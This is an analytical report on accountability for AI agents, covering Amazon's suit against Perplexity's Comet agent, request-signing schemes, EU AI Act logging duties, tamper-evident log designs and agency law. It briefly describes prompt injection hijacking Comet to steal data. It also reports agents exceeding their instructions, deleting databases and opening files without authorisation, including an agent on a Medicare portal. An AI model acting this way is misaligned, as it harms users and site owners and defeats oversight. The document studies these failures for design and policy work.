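Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant can't be the one accessing it, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for letting the agent in. The California claim failed for the same reason. That state's statute also covers a person who causes the access, but the court thought this was still the user.

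As JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes, the appeals court decided the case on access, and the question of authorisation arises only once there has been access. The court therefore did not decide whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal. It also left Amazon other remedies. In comments below a post by McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court says its ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The court added that it was not setting up a new legal regime for agents and had not considered other claims, such as those in tort.

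The outcome depends heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre and sent the user a picture of the screen, its servers would contact Amazon directly, and the court's reasoning would no longer protect it in the same way. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but the design it favours has little to do with whether an agent is secure or identifies itself truthfully.

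It also gives an odd answer to the question of who acted, because the user is now the one who "accessed" Amazon. If Comet was presented as Chrome and a new version was released after Amazon's block, as Amazon says, Perplexity made those decisions, not a user who asked Comet to reorder toothpaste. In the same comments, Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might bring claims against them under its terms or the CFAA. Amazon has little reason to sue its own customers, though it could close their accounts.

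On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September relies on contract law, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

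At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had trimmed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The type of device could matter a good deal under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning if the software on a phone sends its requests by a different route. The case has not reached trial.

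### Perplexity's case: the agent stands in for its user

Perplexity argues that the Assistant follows the user's instructions, and that people may use help to do anything they may do on a website themselves. ZwillGen, another law firm, reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant with autofill, the browser feature that enters an address or a card number, which shops don't expect to be asked about. Amazon replied that the Assistant gets instructions for navigating the store from Perplexity's servers. The comparison does fail on that point, because autofill enters values the user has already supplied, whereas the Assistant may choose the product.

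Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former employee of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, offers a better version of the argument. Browsers have long worked for the user rather than for the website. They can block advertisements, translate a page or help a screen reader to read it aloud, whether or not the site's owner approves. Amazon sells places in its search results to suppliers, so the page it shows is partly advertising. An agent can skip the sponsored products and rank the rest by what the customer cares about. Customers who shop with Comet have deliberately chosen it over Amazon's own pages.

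Perplexity said in a reply, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity's position is that Amazon is trying to suppress a competing AI product.

A ban by Amazon matters more than a ban by a small bookshop, whose customers can take their agent elsewhere. An assistant that can't shop at Amazon is much less useful, so a ban there could decide which assistants survive. Amazon would then be choosing its customers' tools, and it has an interest in choosing tools that show them advertisements. This seems to me the most serious point in Perplexity's favour, but it belongs to competition law, and a statute about breaking into computers gives a court no good way to weigh it.

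The charge that Comet disguised itself is less damning than it sounds, but it has some merit. Educated Guesswork points out that many websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers routinely include each other's names in their user-agent strings. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". A new browser therefore has good reason to look like Chrome at launch. But Amazon's rule only requires an agent to add its name to the string, so Comet could have kept "Chrome" and put "Agent/Comet" after it. Compatibility also doesn't explain the new version that Kaba says appeared within a day of the block.

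### Amazon's case: a shop may set conditions

Amazon's security argument starts from prompt injection. Kaba cites reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent to steal data, and that Comet would visit a phishing site and ask the user for bank details without giving a warning. Kaba also objects that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

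Educated Guesswork accepts that such attacks are possible, with the hostile text coming either from another website or from Amazon's own product pages, where outside sellers supply words and pictures. A successful attacker could order goods for themselves or post fake reviews in the customer's name. But serious flaws in ordinary browsers allow much the same, and Amazon does not seem to pursue browser makers whose security is poor, so Educated Guesswork doubts that the risk of such attacks alone explains the lawsuit.

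That doubt is fair, but ordinary browser flaws can normally be fixed, and nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. Customers who deny placing an order will also often contact Amazon. To investigate, Amazon needs to know whether the customer or an agent placed the order, and its records can't show this if the agent passes for a person using Chrome. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about accounts applies here, because records can't distinguish two actors who share one identity.

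Amazon's complaint that Comet spoils the shopping experience is weaker. Kaba says the Assistant may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Customers can notice these problems and stop using Comet if they mind.

The right to set conditions matters to sites other than Amazon. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade body for publishers, told the Ninth Circuit that news organisations need to manage access to their content to remain economically viable. A rule letting an agent go wherever its user may go would apply equally to Amazon and to a local newspaper, which has no power over anyone's choice of browser.

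Amazon has since applied its terms to a much larger company, Meta. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

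Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is much better founded than its demand for a veto. An agent that places binding orders ought to declare itself, and doing so does its user no harm as long as the shop doesn't punish it. Amazon's terms combine the two demands, but a law could separate them, for instance by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding the largest shops to exclude an identified agent without a security reason. I don't think a court can reach that result by interpreting the word "access".

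### How an agent can sign a web request

Even if Comet had added "Agent/Comet" to its string, Amazon could not have verified it, because any program can send the same text. A signature solves this. Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, and elsewhere are developing a method called Web Bot Auth. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request. In outline it works like this:

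1. The company that operates the agent creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed place on its own website.
2. For each request, its software assembles a short text and signs it with the private key.
3. The text and the signature travel with the request as headers, lines that a website's software reads and a visitor never sees.
4. The website finds the operator's address in the headers, fetches the public key from there, and verifies the signature and the time.
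5. The website decides what to do with this agent.

Simplified, the signed text might read:

```
site:      shop.example
operator:  https://agents.example
created:   14:02:10
expires:   14:03:10
key:       fingerprint of the public key
```

The site's name prevents one shop from reusing the signature at another, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen copy works. But the operator chooses which parts of a request to sign. If it signs only the parts shown above, someone who obtained the headers could attach them to a different order at the same shop within the minute.

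The shop learns that whoever holds the key for agents.example sent the request, but not who the user is or what they agreed to. It also doesn't learn whether agents.example is a reputable company, since anyone can register a web address and publish a key there.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (October 2025) uses the same kind of signature and adds vetting. Visa approves agents and keeps a directory of their public keys, so a shop can look up an agent's key instead of judging an unfamiliar company itself. The signature covers the specific page as well as the site, and includes a one-time number to prevent reuse and a tag indicating whether the agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send signed details that help the shop recognise a returning customer or process the payment.

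| What the agent sends | What it tells the shop about the agent | What it tells the shop about the user |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the user agent string | A claim that anyone can copy | Nothing |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | Which web address vouches for it | Nothing |
| Trusted Agent Protocol messages | That Visa has approved it, and whether it is there to browse or to pay | Optional details, on the agent's word |
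| A mandate that the user signed | Which key the user authorised | What the user permitted |

Signing is awkward for a browser like Comet, which runs on the user's computer. If every copy contains Perplexity's private key, somebody will soon extract it. Perplexity could give each copy its own short-lived key, or have its servers sign every request before the browser sends it. Signing on the servers is easier to control, but it involves Perplexity more closely in each visit. Goldman expects courts to examine closely how agent makers facilitate their users' activities, and a signature from Perplexity on every request would be useful evidence for Amazon.

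An agent that signs its requests is far easier to block than one that passes for a person, so a company that expects shops to block its agent has little to gain from signing. Shops that want agents to identify themselves will probably have to admit some of them.

### An agent on a Medicare portal

Amazon knew within months at most whose agent was in its store. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. The party whose files were at stake had given no permission of any kind, so this case did not involve a conflict between a user's permission and a website's prohibition.

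Three records could have connected the visit to OpenAI sooner. The most ordinary is the portal's own access log. Such logs usually show the time of each request, the file requested and the network address the request came from. But the address often identifies only a cloud provider with thousands of customers, and the provider may not reveal which customer was using it.

If the request had been signed, the operator's name would have been in the government's own records that day, and nobody would have had to wait for OpenAI to come forward. But an agent that can write and run its own programs may send unsigned requests, so the operator has to add the signature at a gateway that handles all outgoing traffic and is outside the agent's reach. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to outgoing requests.

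The remaining record is the operator's own log of outgoing requests. OpenAI could search it for government addresses without help from the sites concerned, and Australian investigators would have more reason to trust it if it were tamper-evident. But the company under investigation holds the log, and has to search it and then report what it finds.

I would put the signed request ahead of the other two because it gives the victim evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill. It would not have shortened the 84 days by itself, since someone at the portal still had to notice that an agent had opened files it was not authorised to open. A delegation token from whoever set the agent its task would have named another responsible party, but it would not have authorised the visit.

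## The EU AI Act: records and human oversight required by law

The operator's own log was one of the records that could have traced the visit to the Medicare portal. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and to design those systems so that people can oversee them. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device or a lift.

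An agent that writes code, books flights or buys shoes would normally be neither, so these duties would not cover most of the agents described so far. Suppose instead that a haulage firm buys a recruitment agent that reads job applications, scores them and proposes rejections, which Petra in the personnel office confirms. The software company that sells the agent under its own name is the provider, and the haulage firm, which uses it at work, is the deployer.

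### Who has to do what, and for how long

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it (European Commission, *Article 12*).

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system's design must let its human overseers do, including interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system "in a safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Stopping Petra's agent safely may need some planning, because halting it halfway through sixty e-mails would leave some applicants without an answer.

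| Duty | Who owes it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, who may leave some measures to the deployer | While the system is in use |
| Keep the logs under its control (Article 19) | Provider | At least six months |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control (Article 26) | Deployer | At least six months for the logs |

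*Article 19*, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same rule for deployers. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the haulage firm may control few logs or none, so its duty to keep them would have little effect.

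The deployer must also act on what its monitoring finds. If the haulage firm has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the agent. It must report any serious incident immediately.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in preparation by national authorities.

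A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment agent that goes on sale to private firms in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change, but the amendment gives no examples. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

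The duties may also shrink for AI in products. The amendments, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let the Commission limit logging and oversight requirements where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

### What an ordinary log can leave out

None of the four articles mentions digital signatures, hashes or any other means of detecting a change to a log. The haulage firm could keep its log in a database that its own administrator can edit. Article 15 sets separate cybersecurity requirements, but these are aimed at outsiders who attack the system, not at an administrator who alters the firm's own records.

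The articles also contain no general requirement to record who approved an action. Petra must be able to override the agent, but the log doesn't have to show that she looked at application 118, or that anyone had authorised her to reject it. Of the four questions about accountability, a log that meets the wording of Article 12 would probably cover who acted, at least by identifying the system. It might not cover who permitted the action or within what limits, and an outsider would have to take the firm's word for the rest.

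Biometric identification has stricter rules:

- The log must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.
- At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate.
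- Police who use such a system to search recorded material for a suspect must ask a judge, or an authority whose decision a court can review, for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. The first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts is exempt.

The rule on police searches comes closest to proof of authorisation, because a named authority permits a particular use for a particular investigation, but it doesn't require a cryptographic signature. The logging rule refers to the people who carry out the two-person check, so when the law waives that check, there may be no names to log.

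*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on work shared between people and AI, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from things system logs miss, such as unclear roles, faulty delegation or the way people exercise oversight. This is good advice about what to record but a doubtful reading of the law, since the legislators could have required reviewers' names in every case but did so only for biometric identification.

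### Guidance and draft standards

Companies may still need better records than the Act's articles describe. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many smaller deployers will point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many firms also have a record-keeping policy but no proof that it covers their AI systems.

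The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying these articles. It also requires separate guidance by 2 September 2027, with a template, on how providers should monitor systems after sale.

Technical standards will probably matter more to engineers, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In May, the European standards bodies sent the first part of their draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), which covers logging, to their national members for comment. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft, though neither standard was finished. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) listed the European version's planned publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months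 before the first duties begin.

These standards could make tamper evidence a normal part of compliance. But they are voluntary, so a provider could still try to show that an ordinary log meets the Act's wording.

### How to detect a changed entry

To build the kind of hash chain described earlier, the software computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ entry *i*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two texts together. Suppose the log contains the four entries below. The firm later faces a complaint, and somebody changes "4 seconds" in entry 3 to "4 minutes". The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

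| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent scores application 118 at 41 out of 100 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 2. Agent proposes rejection | b812 | b812 |
| 3. Petra views the application for 4 seconds | 5d0a | 91f4 |
| 4. Petra confirms the rejection | e27b | 08c6 |

If the culprit changes only the text, entry 3 no longer matches its stored hash. If they also recompute the later hashes, the log is consistent again but ends in 08c6. An auditor who received the original final hash, e27b, on the day of the decision can see that someone has altered the log. The auditor can find which entry changed by comparing the full list with an old copy, but not from the final hashes alone.

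A chain is slow to check when someone cares about only one entry. To confirm that the first entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor has to work through every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

```
               root = H(A ‖ B)
              /               \
      A = H(L1 ‖ L2)     B = H(L3 ‖ L4)
       /       \           /       \
      L1       L2         L3       L4
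```

L1 to L4 are the hashes of the four entries. Changing entry 3 changes L3, B and the root, while L1, L2, L4 and A stay the same. To prove that the original entry 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry, L4 and A. The auditor computes L3 from the entry, then B, then the root, and compares the result with the root received earlier.

The proof for four entries therefore needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The firm can also prove that one applicant's entry is in the log without showing the auditor anyone else's, because the rest of the proof is only hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's and leaves the old entries unchanged.

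### Missing and false entries

Such a log shows that nobody has changed an entry since the software committed it, but not that the firm entered every action or that any entry was true. If the agent can also send rejections from a web-mail account, those may never reach the log. Petra may have left application 118 open for four minutes while she made coffee, and the unaltered entry would still suggest a careful review.

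The auditor who received e27b acted as an outside witness. A regulator or a timestamping service could do the same by receiving the latest root at intervals. Witnesses who compare their roots can also catch a firm that shows one history to a regulator and another to a court. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites Certificate Transparency as a model for such checks. That system keeps public Merkle-tree logs of the certificates that identify websites. But a witness who receives hourly roots can't tell whether the firm dropped an entry from 12:05 before it sent the one o'clock root.

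It is harder to leave actions out of a log if an enforcement point writes it. Suppose every e-mail to an applicant has to go through a component that adds a log entry before it sends the message. An unlogged rejection then can't go out by that route. There must be no other route, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation again. The component should also log the result, because the mail server may fail after the first entry.

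### Mandato: a signed mandate and a log in one place

A design by Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, puts the enforcement point and the log together. Mandato is software that sits between an agent and its tools. It works with MCP, and the tools accept connections only from Mandato. In the haulage firm it might work as follows:

1. The personnel director signs a mandate. It names the agent, permits it to read applications until 30 June, and permits it to send rejections if a person confirms each one.
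2. The agent tries to send a rejection. Mandato compares the request with the mandate and finds that it needs confirmation.
3. Mandato holds the request and shows Petra the rejection beside the clause that requires her approval.
4. It sends or refuses the message, and adds the decision to a hash chain with a reference to the mandate and the result of each check.
5. At intervals it combines recent entries into a Merkle root and has an outside service timestamp it.

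Mandato allows only what a mandate permits, and no language model takes part in the decision. As in Muruaga's system, agents can't pass on more authority than they have, so an agent further down the chain can't remove the director's requirement for confirmation.

Racioppi models the mandate on the mandate contract in Italian civil law, under which one person acts for another. The director would be using a legal form that lawyers already know, although Racioppi accepts that courts have not settled whether a software mandate has the same effect. The design also uses eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification and trust services, under which a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider carries a presumption that its date is correct and that the data has not changed since. Anyone who claimed in a dispute that the haulage firm had later altered its log would have to overcome that presumption.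 The presumption doesn't cover whether the entries were true when the firm made them.

If the director later approves an action that Mandato refused or sent for confirmation, the approval becomes a new entry and the old one remains. An investigator can therefore tell whether permission was given beforehand or afterwards, which a database field marked "approved" might not show.

Racioppi thinks the decisive point under Article 12 is that a firm can show that its logs are complete and unaltered. This would be a sensible requirement, but it goes beyond the article's wording. The case for it would be stronger if the Commission's guidelines adopted it.

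Nobody has yet shown how well Mandato works. Racioppi calls it a system under construction and reports no tests, but sets out a plan to test it against targets it could fail. In 95 per cent of automatically permitted calls, the added delay should be no more than 5 per cent of the typical time a tool takes. Every call should appear in the log, even after crashes. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they abandon them, which is a useful test of whether staff will tolerate the system. Racioppi concedes that an operator can suppress entries before the next timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals between timestamps or a second signatory.

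### Right to History: a log on the user's own computer

Zhang proposes a right to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on one's own computer. Zhang's program, PunkGo, checks each action an agent submits against its permissions and a budget, then adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The user can also require approval for certain kinds of action. PunkGo holds these actions until the user responds, and records both the request and the response.

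Zhang built PunkGo and ran small tests on a desktop computer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the third of five entries directly in the database | The altered entry fails verification |
| Submit 15 permitted and 5 forbidden actions | PunkGo records all 15, refuses the other 5 and leaves no entry for them |
| Check ten inclusion proofs with separate software | All ten pass |
| Measure speed | About 400 actions a second, with a typical delay of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
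| Prove one entry among 10,000 | 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, in about 19 milliseconds |

A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. Zhang considers this an implementation fault that better code can fix. The speeds are ample for one person's agent. But the tests come from the program's designer and check that it does what the designer intended.

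The record is also less complete than the name of the right suggests. The agent runs each command itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not whether it is true. An agent that deletes a folder and submits nothing leaves no trace, unless other software forces every action through PunkGo. Zhang acknowledges that the program records what agents claim, and leaves isolating the agent to others. Someone with full control of the computer can also stop PunkGo and rebuild the tree. Detecting that would require a root stored elsewhere, and PunkGo can export roots but doesn't yet publish them.

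Leaving refused actions out of the record makes an investigator's job harder. If a prompt injection makes an agent try to open the payroll folder forty times, those attempts are the best sign that something has gone wrong. Mandato logs refusals, and Zhang describes recording them as an optional extension. PunkGo instead relies on its budget to discourage probing. If a user rejects a held request, the agent loses 20 per cent of the units the action would have used. In Zhang's test, a rejection took 3 units from a budget of 1,000, so at that rate a user could reject more than 300 requests before the budget stopped the agent.

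Most individuals wouldn't need to comply with Articles 12 and 14, because the Act's definition of a deployer, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Zhang's argument that PunkGo would let individuals comply by themselves makes more sense for a self-employed person who runs a high-risk system at work.

### Personal data, staff and storage

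A useful log of job applications contains names, scores and perhaps reasons for rejection. Data protection law can require a firm to delete such data, while a tamper-evident log is designed to reveal deletions. The Act creates this conflict for the police. The log of a biometric search must include the input that produced a match, which could be a picture of someone's face. If a judge refuses permission for the search, the police must delete the personal data linked to it, but they must still record each search in the police file.

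One solution is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and build the tree from the encrypted text. Destroying the key makes the entries unreadable, but the hashes still match, so an auditor can confirm that an entry existed at that point. Zhang describes this method but hasn't implemented it. The method fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or of the readable text.

Mandato can store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value, and the firm can reveal the original later if it is needed in a dispute. A score from 0 to 100 is easy to guess, so the software has to add randomness before hashing it, as AP2 does for shopping carts.

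A log of who approved what also records how staff work. An entry showing that Petra spent four seconds on an application is good evidence of careless oversight. But a month of such entries would let her manager rank her against her colleagues and press her to go faster, which would make the oversight worse. Article 26 requires an employer to inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work, but being informed gives them no say in how the firm uses the log. The firm could replace names with codes that only an investigator can match to people, and bar managers from using the log to assess performance. Managers could ignore that ban, so the log should also record who consults it.

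Storage is a smaller problem. If the agent logs 5,000 events a day at 2 kilobytes each, six months of entries take up about 1.8 gigabytes, and the hashes of a Merkle tree add about 58 megabytes. If the firm also keeps a one-megabyte copy of the document or screen behind each event, the total rises to more than 900 gigabytes. Tamper evidence therefore adds little to the storage bill, most of which comes from keeping the copies. A firm that omits them to save money may have a well-protected record that Petra clicked "confirm" but no copy of what she saw.

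### When the record protects the firm

The provider decides most of what the log contains, and the provider and the haulage firm keep it. Both have an interest in showing that a human made the decision. In IAPP's article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, specialists point out that if the system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. If Petra has to confirm 400 rejections a day, a log with her name on every one makes it easy to blame her, even though the firm set the workload and the provider designed the score. A fair record would also show who set her targets and which version of the scoring method was in use.

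Jonas, applicant number 118, is in a weaker position than either of them. Article 26 requires the firm to tell him that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about him. He can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision, request his personal data under data protection law, or complain to an authority. But none of the four articles gives him a right to see the log. If the firm rejects him in January and he learns in September that the agent marked down applicants with career gaps, the firm may already have deleted the log entries.

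An authority that acts in time has better ways to obtain and preserve records. The EU's AI Office, which supervises systems built by the same company that developed the underlying general-purpose model, can inspect premises, copy records and order an operator to retain documents. National authorities supervise most other systems. All these authorities depend on what the firm recorded and on somebody complaining before the logs expire.

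Jonas wouldn't have to depend on the firm's copy if he had his own. The rejection e-mail could include the log entry for his application and the few hundred bytes that prove its place in the tree. If a witness had kept the root from that day, Jonas could show a court in September what the firm had recorded in January. An applicant whose e-mail came without a valid proof would also have a reason to ask whether the firm had logged the decision.

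## What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Mode relied on | What failed or could fail | Evidence left behind | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and PocketOS | Policy: written instructions | Agents broke the instructions, and their access let them | Platform records, customers' posts, the agents' own explanations | The platforms and their customers, but only to the public |
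| Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon | Policy; OpenAI adds software that it runs itself | Anthropic couldn't see a breach, and OpenAI's classifiers may miss one | Court files about the contracts, and any secret records of use | Officials, to Congress; the companies, in court |
| CaMeL | Architecture | Wrong rules, or a route around the interpreter | The program, the labels and the rule behind each call, if the operator logs them | Whoever wrote or relaxed the rule |
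| Delegation tokens | Proof of authorisation | Nobody compares the action with the limits, or the signer had no authority to give | Signed limits and, in some designs, the chain of agents | The user or firm that gave permission |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Proof of authorisation, which shops and payment companies check | Manipulation before signing, or a second use of an open mandate | Signed mandates and receipts | The user, the agent's supplier, the shop or a payment company |
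| Amazon v. Perplexity | Policy: terms of service, then a lawsuit | The agent entered the store against Amazon's wishes | Server logs that may not separate agent from customer | Perplexity, in court |
| EU AI Act | Policy: a law that requires logs and human oversight | The log omits who approved an action, or someone alters it | Ordinary logs, for at least six months | Providers and deployers, to the authorities |

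The evidence differs from row to row. The deleted databases, the Pentagon dispute and Amazon's lawsuit are real events. The weaknesses of CaMeL, delegation tokens and AP2 come mostly from tests and specifications, and the EU duties don't apply yet. So the table can't show that signatures work better than rules. Far more people have given agents written instructions than signed mandates, so instructions have had many more chances to fail.

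In every case, someone other than the agent has to answer for what happened. The cases differ more in who holds the evidence. A shop or booking site that receives a signed permission keeps its own copy. In most of the other cases, an outsider has to ask a party to the dispute for its records.

### Rules leave room for judgement

People can break a written rule for a good reason and explain themselves afterwards. The breach also gives a forum, in Bovens's sense, something specific to ask about.

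Rules cover some conduct that barriers miss. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, participants described agents that did more than they had been asked to do without crossing any permission boundary. Such overreach can be identified only by comparing what the agent did with the wording of its task.

A rule may neither restrain the agent nor lead to consequences for anyone else. An unenforced rule can even weaken accountability, because after an accident the company that wrote it can present it as proof of care and blame the agent's user. A forum reviewing the accident should ask what the company did to detect breaches. If the company did nothing, the rule is poor evidence of care.

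### Barriers leave no room for a good excuse

The legal scholar Roger Brownsword studies technological management, the use of design instead of rules to control conduct. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he observes that rules address what people ought to do, while the strictest technological measures address only what they can do.

His example is the drone that closed London's Gatwick airport for two days shortly before Christmas 2018. Some people called for stricter rules, and the government later extended the drone no-fly zone around airports to three miles. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone near an airport.

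Such technology could have kept the airport open, which would have helped passengers more than a prosecution. But it would also ground a drone that firefighters needed to find a survivor beside the runway, unless the designer had allowed for that. Under a rule, the pilot could fly anyway and explain the emergency to a court, whereas a barrier prevents the flight, so no court considers whether it would have been justified.

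Brownsword also points out that private companies act as regulators when they build such measures. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asks whether the principles of legality that the philosopher Lon Fuller set out for rules could apply to this kind of control. At least one, that rules should be public, would be easy to apply to agents. A bank could publish each limit, name whoever set it and provide a way to request an exception. That would answer much of the objection, because a named person could lift the limit and explain why.

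### A signature can name the wrong person

A signed permission makes it harder for an organisation to say that "the system" did something, but the person who signed may have had little control over the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that people may blame an operator who had only limited control over the system. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

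Petra, who confirms hundreds of rejections a day for the haulage firm, could easily end up in this position. A cryptographic signature might make things worse for her, because it looks like stronger evidence than a click that she made a decision, even if she had no time to read the application.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that an approval may mean little. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds on each.

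Some of these approvals were reasonable. The most often approved of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without it, the approval rate falls to 32 per cent. The participants also had no real money or data at stake. But about a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

People may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

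### Responsibility without a signature

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and proposes its own architecture to close it. It is right about what the protocols record, but courts can assign responsibility on incomplete evidence, and have long done so when one person acts for another.

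The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main American rules. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act as it does. Apparent authority, which came up with Ines's ticket, depends instead on the outsider's reasonable belief, which must be traceable to what the principal has said or done.

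Suppose the clinic employs a human clerk, Tom, who has ordered equipment from the same supplier for years. The manager tells him to spend no more than 500 euros on any order, and the next day he orders a printer for 900. Tom has no actual authority to place this order, but under these rules the clinic probably has to pay, because it let the supplier deal with him and didn't tell the supplier about the new limit. Tom has also breached his duty to stay within his authority, so the clinic may have a claim against him.

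If an AI agent places the same order, the supplier's argument is much the same, but the clinic has no person like Tom to hold to account. A textbook by Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or program cannot legally be an agent. One reason, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), is that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control and software doesn't. Some scholars want to change this. One of them, cited in the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), would have agency law recognise programs as agents but keep their makers responsible for any damage the programs cause.

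An AI agent also can't create apparent authority by claiming to have permission. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the alleged agent's own acts. The supplier has to point to something the clinic did, such as giving the agent a company e-mail address and paying its earlier orders.

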